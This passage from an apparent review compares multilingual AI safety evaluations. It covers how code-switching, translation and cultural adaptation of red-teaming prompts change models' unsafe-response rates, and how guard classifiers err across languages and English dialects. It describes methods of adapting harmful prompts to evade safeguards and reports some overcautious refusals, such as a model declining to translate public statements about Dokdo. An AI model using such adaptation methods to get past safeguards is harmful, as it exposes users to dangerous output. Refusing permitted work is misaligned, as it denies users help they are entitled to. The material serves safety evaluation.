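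Akinode and colleagues, by contrast, found that code-switching the prompts lowered the average unsafe rate in all six models tested, by 0.9 to 7.9 points, compared with writing them wholly in an African language. Deflections also became less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most. Its deflections fell by 15.4 points and its harmful answers by 7.9, so its refusals rose by about 23. The English words probably made the topic of the request easier for the model to identify.

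The averages don't show the increases in some languages, such as five points for DeepSeek 3.2 in Yoruba. The two studies also mixed languages differently. Yoo and colleagues used synthetic mixtures, whereas Akinode and colleagues gave a model examples by fluent bilingual speakers and had people correct its output until it read naturally. Natural code-switching may be easier for a model to follow. If so, results from artificial mixtures are weak evidence of how well safeguards work for people who mix languages every day.

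### Varying language and setting separately

An adapted prompt in Korean differs from its English original in both language and setting. Lee and colleagues designed the main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* to separate the two. It has 1,235 tasks on threats to national security and public safety, and 670 of them refer to particular places, people or institutions. Each of those 670 comes in four versions:

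| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **In English** | original | adapted only |
| **In Korean** | translated only | translated and adapted |

Native Korean speakers replaced each American reference by hand with a comparable Korean one. Groom Lake, an American military test site, became the Anheung Test Site. The other 565 tasks have no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version. LLM judges scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, using up to seven yes-or-no questions weighted by severity.

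Changing the setting lowered the harm score by about four points on average, compared with about 10 for changing the language. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language effect, at 28 points. All 14 models gave less harmful answers to English prompts with a Korean setting than to the American originals, although Lee and colleagues had expected Korean settings to get around safeguards built with American examples in mind.

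The effects of language and setting are not always additive. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean lowered harm scores by seven or eight points less when the setting was also Korean. A test that only translated the American prompts would therefore overstate how much switching to Korean lowers these models' harm scores on prompts about Korea.

Lower harm scores also don't necessarily mean greater caution. When Lee and colleagues left out refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. A model that complied with requests but was less capable in Korean would produce the same pattern. A model may also have less information about a Korean test site than about an American one, so its answers would reveal less.

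With plain requests, the language effect reversed for the open models from outside Korea but not for the closed ones. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean and Kanana 2 complied 7.1 points less often, while the other two showed almost no difference.

### Korean studies with the opposite result

Kim, Lim and colleagues found that local content made Korean prompts more effective. Their method, CAGE, reduces an English prompt to a skeleton, with slots for elements such as the act, the target and the method. It then fills the slots with material from Korean laws, court decisions, news and online forums. For comparison, they translated the same prompts directly and also had GPT-4.1 adapt them from its own knowledge of Korea. These are the unsafe-response rates for plain requests:

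| Model | Translated | Adapted by GPT-4.1 | Adapted from Korean sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28.2% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.6% | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 14.6% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 11.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

Prompts based on Korean sources had the highest attack success rate against every model. GPT-4.1's adaptations had a smaller effect and lowered the rate for Gemma 2, which suggests that adding Korean names is not enough.

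The prompts built from Korean sources were also more specific, and Kim, Lim and colleagues tested whether that explained the difference. Adding American detail to English prompts cut Llama 3.1's unsafe rate from 16.7% to 8.6%, while adding Korean detail to Korean prompts raised it from 32.4% to 43.8%, so more detail does not always make a prompt more effective. The researchers put the remaining "culture effect" for Llama 3.1 at 35 points, but this figure compares Korean prompts about Korea with English prompts about America, so it combines the effects of language and setting. Only the two mixed versions in Lee and colleagues' design could separate them.

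In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) extended the method to Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They matched 500 adapted prompts in each language with 500 translations of the same English originals, and tested four open models. The adapted prompts had a higher unsafe-response rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to cultural context. However, the adapted prompts were also rewritten to include all the elements of a harmful request, so some of the difference may come from clearer requests.

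Lee and colleagues also cite *KSAFE-MM* as a result opposite to theirs, but its evidence is weaker. Its like-for-like comparison covers only one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, whose unsafe rate was 37.4% on translated prompts and 40.1% on adapted ones. Nine of the 12 models had a lower unsafe rate on the part of the test built from Korean controversies than on the general part. Kim, An and colleagues do not attribute that gap to culture because the two parts differ in topics, images and question templates.

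*KSAFE-MM* shows that a model can be too cautious about local subjects. One model refused to translate some public statements about Dokdo, islets that Korea controls and Japan claims, or explain why the statements caused controversy. HyperCLOVA X had the lowest unsafe rate on the Korean part, 10.4%, but refused 51.0% of the prompts.

Lee and colleagues attribute the conflict with *CAGE* to differences in method. *CAGE* covers many kinds of harm with model-generated prompts and scores each answer as a success or failure. *ROK-FORTRESS* uses expert jailbreaks on security threats, which people adapted, and scores the answers in detail. For *KSAFE-MM*, they point to the added images and new queries about Korean history and society. They also suggest that local content exposes weaknesses in models with little safety training, while the leading models may treat Korean as a sign of risk.

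Test conditions seem to explain part of the conflict. *CAGE* tested small open models with plain requests, and under similar conditions Lee and colleagues also found open models less safe in Korean. But their result concerns language, while the comparison in *CAGE* keeps the language the same and changes the content. The remaining conflict more likely comes from what each team changed. Swapping one military site for another doesn't change the harm, whereas building a prompt from Korean court cases and forum posts can produce a request that safety training never covered.

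### Smaller studies of African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared wording more closely in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili versions of prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each prompt and then wrote a second version in the phrasing and idiom of their community. The team tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

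Localising the prompts made no consistent difference. The average probability that a model would produce a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal translations and 1.15% for the localised versions. Both figures are very low, partly because the measure counts only stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and its equivalents, and misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

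Native speakers also read the answers and found that the models often misunderstood both versions. In several cases the literal translation conveyed the request better. Local idiom can therefore make a prompt more realistic but harder for a weak model to follow, which would lead to more deflections. The speakers also found real safety failures, such as Mistral answering a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

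Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger effect when prompts were written directly in four West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

These figures are weak evidence of a language gap. Each language has only 14 prompts, so one answer moves a rate by seven percentage points. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I can't", and would have missed a refusal in Yoruba unless the answer was very short. Faruna acknowledges both limits. The paper also defines its main metric as the share of English refusals lost in another language, but the published values are differences between the two refusal rates. Under that definition, the loss for Igala should be 0.61, not 0.55.

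The largest problem is that the English baseline requests were blunt, while those in the other languages were framed as a story, a historical question or a piece of folklore. A model might refuse the blunt version and answer the framed one in any language.

### What adaptation adds and what it confounds

Every prompt in *TukaBench* also exists in English, so it can show how much of the effect comes from content alone. The table gives unsafe-response rates for six models. The arrow again runs from the English rate to the rate for the African languages, here averaged over all seven.

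| Model | JailbreakBench prompts | Adapted to Africa | Locally authored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% → 15% | 23% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% → 3% | 7% → 11% | 9% → 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% → 32% | 17% → 38% | 23% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 4% | 11% → 8% | 20% → 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% → 18% | 21% → 23% | 23% → 22% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 22% → 20% |

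Moving the prompts to African settings made the models less safe in English too. In eight of the nine models with full results by language, adaptation raised the rate in English more than it raised the average rate in African languages. Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests using only translated prompts underestimate the risk. The figures support this, but they also show that much of the added risk has nothing to do with the African languages. JailbreakBench is public and widely used, and developers may have trained their models on requests very similar to its prompts. The adapted prompts are also more detailed than the originals.

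DeepSeek 3.2's results show how the choice of baseline can mislead. The model gave harmful answers to 20% of the locally written prompts in African languages and to 22% of the English versions of those prompts. It gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts, so comparing only these with the African-language prompts, as the design of *LSR* does, would suggest a language gap of 20 points.

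When Akinode and colleagues adapted the prompts, DeepSeek 3.2's deflection rate in the African languages rose from about 12% to 25%, which may have kept its unsafe rate down. A model that is better at Hausa or Yoruba might therefore show a larger gap.

Adaptation can also matter less than the language. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 22.2% of the translated prompts in Korean and 62.7% in Khmer. Adapting the prompts raised the rate by only seven or eight percentage points in either language.

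The stronger argument for local prompts is that they cover more kinds of failure. *How I Aligned Your Model* used them for that reason, "rather than as a stronger attack", and found failures that translated prompts had missed. The kinds of failure also differ by country. For prompts about false or misleading information, Choi and colleagues found that adaptation raised the unsafe rate by 20.3 points in Thai and lowered it by 15.5 points in Korean, so no single correction to translated test results would work for both languages.

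## Audits of content filters in different languages

The experiments described so far tested whether models refuse harmful requests. The guard classifiers around a model need separate tests. These are easier to run, since a guard returns a label instead of an answer that someone has to grade. A fair test needs both harmful and harmless texts, because a guard that flags everything would get a perfect score on harmful texts alone.

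### How developers train a guard

Most current guards are language models that developers have trained further on texts labelled safe or unsafe. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI describes how it trained a small open guard. The company wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories and had language models generate prompts for them. For each kind of harmful request, it also generated a harmless one with a similar topic and vocabulary, so that the guard could not rely on alarming words alone. Other models then translated these pairs into 46 languages.

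The company translated only the harmful prompts for an early version of the guard, which learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The final training data has harmless examples in every language, but harmful prompts make up 45% of the English records and only 25–36% of those in the other language groups. This difference may teach the guard to give lower scores outside English.

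About 62% of the training and evaluation records are translations, which are hardest to check in the languages with the least data. In a trial with Amharic, an automated checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts for losing their original intent, although manual review found the translations accurate. The company turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

### Why one threshold gives different error rates

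A content filter's score, such as the probability that a text is unsafe, can mean something different in another language, so a threshold that works for English may not work for that language.

Suppose a content filter scores texts from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. In each language, the scores of harmless texts and the scores of harmful texts each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

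| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 70 | 98% | 2% |
| All scores lower | 15 | 55 | 69% | under 0.1% |
| All scores higher | 45 | 85 | over 99.9% | 31% |
| Scores closer together | 40 | 60 | 84% | 16% |

A threshold of 35 restores the English error rates in a language where all scores are lower than in English, and a threshold of 65 does so where they are all higher. Where the scores of harmful and harmless texts are closer together, the product could catch 98% of harmful texts only by blocking half of the harmless ones.

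*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found such a shift between French and Portuguese in an open toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. Its typical score for harmless texts that resemble hate speech was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged 42% of these texts in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of hateful texts in French and 25% in Portuguese. The classifier barely separated hateful from harmless text in either language, so changing the threshold would mostly have reduced one type of error by increasing the other.

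### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard

By their developers' counts, the content filter PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers 119. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the multilingual training data for such filters is mostly machine-translated English safety data.

The same paper tested both guards in 11 of the 17 languages that PolyGuard covers. Native speakers had written or checked the test texts. The hateful texts contain no slurs or explicit insults, while the harmless ones resemble hate speech, for instance by quoting abuse to condemn it.

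| Language | PolyGuard: false alarms | PolyGuard: missed hate | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Dutch | 58.9% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 10.0% |
| French | 63.0% | 5.0% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| Polish | 63.9% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Mandarin | 61.2% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

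These guards were built to screen requests to a chatbot, and the harmless texts are deliberately difficult, so everyday false-alarm rates should be much lower. The differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates. PolyGuard has both its highest false-alarm rate and its second-highest miss rate in Arabic. Hindi in Latin letters has the fewest false alarms with both guards, so it would look like the best-served language if judged on false alarms alone.

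The paper also measured how often a guard scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. PolyGuard reached 87% in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi. Individual native speakers classified the texts with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the texts were not inherently ambiguous.

A larger guard did not solve the problem. Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average in the other nine languages from 65% to 81%, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59%, and romanised Hindi stayed at 54%.

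Training data may explain the Hindi result. Astroware, for example, instructed its translation models to write Hindi in Devanagari and never in Latin letters. If other developers do the same, their guards get little training on the romanized Hindi that many people type. The paper's three authors are affiliated with a company that sells moderation systems, although the tests used only public data and open models.

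### UbuntuGuard

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. In their policy-based test, each conversation comes with a set of rules, and the guard must decide whether the assistant broke them. A service could use such rules to reflect local law or custom.

The test items were based on questions from 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and the team discarded those that scored low on an automated quality check. This left 2,307 test items across the ten languages.

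Abdullahi and colleagues compared three settings: conversation and rules both in English, an African-language conversation with English rules (mixed), and both in the African language (fully localised). They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are violations. If half the conversations break the rules, as the paired design implies, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67 out of 100.

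| Model | Judges by | English | Mixed | Fully localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | fixed categories | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | fixed categories | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | fixed categories | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | supplied rules | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | supplied rules | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
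| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | supplied rules | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general model) | supplied rules | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Guards with fixed categories are at a disadvantage even in English, because a conversation can break a local rule without fitting any of their categories. For these guards, the change in score between settings is better evidence about the effect of language than the score itself.

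PolyGuard's scores are stable, but always below the scores it would get by flagging every conversation. It also missed more violations in English than in the African languages. The main results do not include false-alarm rates, so it may have recognised more violations in the African languages or simply flagged more conversations, whether or not they contained violations.

Eleven of the 15 models in the full comparison did better when the rules stayed in English. A developer serving Hausa speakers might therefore want to keep the guard's rules in English. But poor translation of the rules may explain part of the difference. Before filtering, the Igbo rules had an average quality score of 43%, compared with 92% for the Igbo conversations.

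In the fully localised setting, the average error rate across a selection of models was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The last two figures are rough because they come from only 74 and 39 test items, but they are not far from the 50% error rate that random guessing would give on a yes-or-no question.

### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests both guards and the models they protect on the same set of prompts. It has about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the relevant countries, then two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected their machine translations. The English and African-language versions have the same African setting, so they differ only in language.

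The simplest task was to label each prompt safe or unsafe. In the African languages, nearly half of the dedicated guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less, on a version of the metric where random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models mostly flagged harmless ones. General models did better, with AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, reaching 90.6%.

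Naming the category of harm was much harder. This matters when a product responds differently to different harms, for instance by showing a helpline number for self-harm. The best closed models averaged about 54% across ten categories, and no dedicated guard averaged more than 33%. Language was only part of the problem, since Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, another model adapted to African languages, scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages. Categories such as "systemic risks" and "ethical and moral risk" are vague enough to cause errors in any language.

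For the third task, models answered the prompts, and an LLM judge scored how well they handled the risk. To score well, a model had to answer safe prompts usefully and give a clear refusal or safe alternative for unsafe ones. Deflections lowered its score.

| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 |
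| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 78.4 | 50.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, after fine-tuning | 84.4 | 68.7 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, after fine-tuning | 83.0 | 73.9 |

Fine-tuning on prompts paired with suitable answers or refusals roughly halved the gap between English and the African languages for both models, mainly by replacing deflections with proper refusals. But when Azime and colleagues instead trained AfriqueQwen3.5 4B to state a safety label and category before answering, its score in African languages fell to 38.5. Even the better method lowered the model's score for understanding local culture from 58.2 to 47.8. The test scenarios were new to the models but came from the same process as the training data, so gains on real users' requests may be smaller.

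The team also trained a guard with 270 million parameters and found it competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is over 30 times larger. ShieldGemma 9B is a weak baseline, averaging only 53.1% on the labelling task, but the result is still useful for services that cannot afford to run a large model on every message.

### False alarms

A modest false-alarm rate can affect many people because most requests are harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a guard with the error rates in the threshold example would block about 23 of the 990 harmless requests in English and about 157 in the language where the scores are closer together.

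*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) shows that false alarms can rise without any loss of detection. It tested general-purpose models as filters on 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails per language. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% after translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The corresponding rates rose from 10.0% to 13.7% for GPT-4o and from 24.1% to 43.3% for Grok-3.

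Claude Sonnet 4 did worst in Bangla, where it wrongly flagged 52 legitimate emails (30.6%), compared with four in English. The published precision figures imply that it caught all nine phishing emails in Bangla and eight in English. Measuring detection alone would therefore have made Bangla speakers appear slightly better protected, even though they would have lost nearly a third of their legitimate email. Nine phishing emails are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the false-alarm figures come from a larger sample. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

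Guards with similar overall scores can also differ in how much harmless text they block. *Exstill* (2026) reports that, in the developer's own test, a new guard called Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within a point of Qwen3Guard 4B at identifying harm but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It flagged 9.8% of harmless texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The test covered English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, so it does not show whether the advantage extends to low-resource languages.

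### How far guards disagree

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, compared 11 existing guards on the same prompts. They had language models write the prompts directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Turkish, Korean and two varieties of French, using rules drawn from local AI regulations and policy documents. These are the average results for the simplest harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts:

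| Guard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard did no better than chance. On harder prompts with more local context, Qwen3Guard 8B raised almost no false alarms but detected only 4% of the harmful prompts.

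Much of this spread comes from differing definitions of harm. Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each prompt, while the other guards applied their own categories. Those categories may not count a breach of a local AI regulation as harmful, whatever language the prompt is in.

Guards disagree considerably even in English. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards of similar size on 308,308 English sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and put more weight on privacy and intellectual property.

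Two guards may disagree about a Yoruba prompt for reasons other than language. An audit can separate the effect of language from other causes by giving each guard the same prompts in English, as Azime and colleagues did.

Stranisci and colleagues also report that human annotators would keep 91.3% of the content that guards flagged. This figure is not an estimate of the usual false-alarm rate, because the sample of 500 sentences was weighted towards cases where the systems disagreed, and the two students who judged it were deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether to block it in a chat.

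### Whether a filter can make up for weak refusals

Guards and models are likely to fail in the same languages. Developers often build guards on general models, as Astroware did with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so a guard can be weak in the same languages as its base model. Both also depend on safety examples, which are scarce outside English. In AfriGuard, training Tiny Aya Earth to answer or refuse appropriately also raised its F1 score for labelling prompts in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%, which suggests that the two tasks require much the same knowledge.

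Models that label prompts well do not always handle risk well in their own answers. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best open model at labelling prompts in African languages, but it scored only 55.1 out of 100 for handling risk in its answers, partly because the judge penalised garbled text. A model that can detect a harmful request but not respond to it properly could still be useful as a filter, including for its own prompts.

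A filter adds less protection the more its failures overlap with the model's. If the filter misses 30% of harmful requests in a language and the model gives harmful answers to 20%, then 6% would get past both if the failures were independent. If the filter missed every request that the model answers harmfully, 20% would get past both and the filter would add no protection. Azime and colleagues tested filters and models on the same prompts but do not report this overlap. A developer could measure it by running one set of prompts through the whole product.

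A developer can make a filter stricter by lowering its threshold, but this is a good substitute for refusals only if the filter can separate harmful from harmless text in the language being filtered. On the Arabic hate-speech test, PolyGuard barely separated the two and already flagged 69% of the harmless texts. Lowering its threshold would catch some of the hate speech it missed, but would also block even more harmless Arabic text.

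## Studies of dialects within a language

Test results for "English" or "Arabic" usually describe the standard variety of the language. The same guardrail may work differently for someone who writes in a dialect. The first evidence of this came from filters for abusive posts on social media, which are trained on labelled examples much as guard classifiers are.

### The 2019 studies of abuse filters

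In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They compared how often each classifier flagged tweets in African American English and in standard American English.

Tweets carry no dialect label, so Davidson and colleagues inferred dialect from the wording. They used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 by matching tweets with location data to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. The model learned which words were associated with which population groups, so it could estimate how much of any tweet's wording was typical of each group. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose wording was, on average, at least 80% typical of one group, which gave them 1.1 million tweets in African American English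 and 14.5 million in standard English. The method identifies dialect rather than race, since many African Americans do not write in this dialect and some people of other backgrounds do.

The classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 17.8% of the tweets in African American English abusive and another 11.1% hateful, compared with 8.0% and 6.1% of those in standard English. Across all five classifiers, the rate was higher for tweets in African American English in nine of 11 comparisons.

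Nobody had checked which of the tweets were really abusive, so these figures do not prove that the classifiers were wrong. Part of the gap also comes from a single word, a respelled form of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually. It appeared in about 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others. In both groups, the same classifier labelled over 90% of the tweets containing it as hateful. Those tweets account for about 1.9 of the 5 percentage points between 11.1% and 6.1%. When the researchers compared only tweets containing this word, most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed.

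Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured false alarms directly in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, using tweets labelled by humans. One of their classifiers labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It was less likely to pass toxic tweets as harmless when they were in African American English (1.1%) than in white-aligned English (7.9%).

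Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because the classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the others. Its false-alarm rate of 46.3% on the tweets in African American English is compatible with that accuracy only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of them offensive. The classifier could therefore score well by calling almost all of them offensive.

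Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which avoids inferring dialect from words. The classifier rated tweets by African American authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors, compared with about twice as often when the researchers grouped tweets by inferred dialect.

### How labels and sampling produced the bias

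Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With no further information, workers answered yes in 42.5% of judgements of tweets in African American English. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the tweet author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 follow-up in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

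The way researchers collected tweets added to the problem. Abuse is rare in ordinary tweets, so they searched for posts containing words from lists of hateful terms. Some of those words are common in African American English, and one dataset had a disproportionate number of tweets in the dialect, many containing a word that annotators considered offensive. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat other, harmless features of the dialect as signs of abuse.

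One of the five datasets had expert labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, but the classifier trained on it still flagged 2.3% of tweets in African American English as sexist, compared with 1.2% of those in standard English.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a developer could remove the bias without collecting new labels. One method trained the classifier to rely less on dialect. Another trained it on only the third of the examples that were hardest for it, in the hope of discarding those it could classify from superficial cues.

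The researchers then tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If people had labelled the original tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

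| Method | False alarms, African American English | Flagged tweets, African American authors | Flagged tweets, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Discouraging reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best, although most of the false alarms remained. Training on the hardest examples cut the false-alarm rate by three points but barely changed the gap between Black and white authors. The actual rates are probably higher than these figures, because the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. If an annotator wrongly labeled a tweet toxic and the classifier flagged it, that counted as a correct detection.

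### Image filters in five English dialects

A newer audit, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), covers filters that screen requests to image generators. It started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, giving 23,080 dialect prompts.

The researchers ran all the prompts through three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier from 2022, and LatentGuard, from 2024, compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts. The third, OpenAI's moderation tool, is the closest to what commercial products use.

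| Variety of English | NSFW-T: detection | NSFW-T: false alarms | LatentGuard: detection | LatentGuard: false alarms | OpenAI: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
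| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's false-alarm rate doubled in African American English and nearly tripled in Chicano English, but halved in Jamaican English and hardly changed in Indian English. "Non-standard English" is therefore too broad a category for a filter test, since averaging the five dialects would combine large increases with a decrease.

The two large increases in false alarms reflect different faults. In the bell-curve model of a filter's scores, NSFW-T's averages for harmful and harmless prompts are about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both standard and African American English, but the scores are higher in African American English. Raising the score needed to block a prompt would bring false alarms back to 15.6% and still catch about 73% of harmful prompts. In Chicano English, the averages are only about 0.9 standard deviations apart, and the same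 correction would cut detection from 76% to about 44%. Even the correction for African American English requires the product to recognise which dialect a user is writing in.

The share of harmful prompts that LatentGuard flags rises from 37.3% to 52.4% in African American English. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but the filter is meant to flag harmful prompts, so the rise improves protection. The drawback is that false alarms also rise, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

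OpenAI's tool made the opposite error. Its detection rate for harmful text was 4.6 percentage points lower in Jamaican English and 3.1 points lower in African American English than in standard English, relative drops of about 15% and 10%. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.3%. The low detection rate of 30% may be partly due to the choice of prompts, since over a third of the harmful ones concern cartoon characters, logos or political subjects, which probably fall outside the tool's categories.

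### Separating dialect from unfamiliar text

A filter might react to any unusual spelling, whether or not it belongs to a dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance with CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a mathematical space, and repeated the process with five sets of typos. If dialect had a larger effect than typos, unfamiliarity alone could not explain the dialect's effect.

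In the control, typos changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so they explain almost none of the 28-point rise in Chicano English or the 17-point rise in African American English.

The result is less clear for OpenAI's tool. Its detection rate fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos alone lowered it by 2.8 points, so unfamiliar spelling could explain over half of the drop. In African American English, the rate fell by 3.1 points, and typos alone lowered it by 1.2. Most of LatentGuard's extra false alarms in African American English also appeared with typos. Dialect speakers are affected whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because training a filter on misspelled text might fix part of the problem.

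The control does not rule out changes in tone. GPT-5.4 rendered "exhausted" as "tired as hell" in one African American English prompt, and a filter may react to the mild swearing more than to the grammar. The researchers checked the meaning by having another model translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. An LLM judge gave the original and the back-translation the same harm rating in 94.9% of cases. This check shows that the dialect prompts kept the original content, but it could miss added slang that disappears in the back-translation. No native speakers wrote or reviewed the prompts, and the researchers do not claim that they represent how any community writes.

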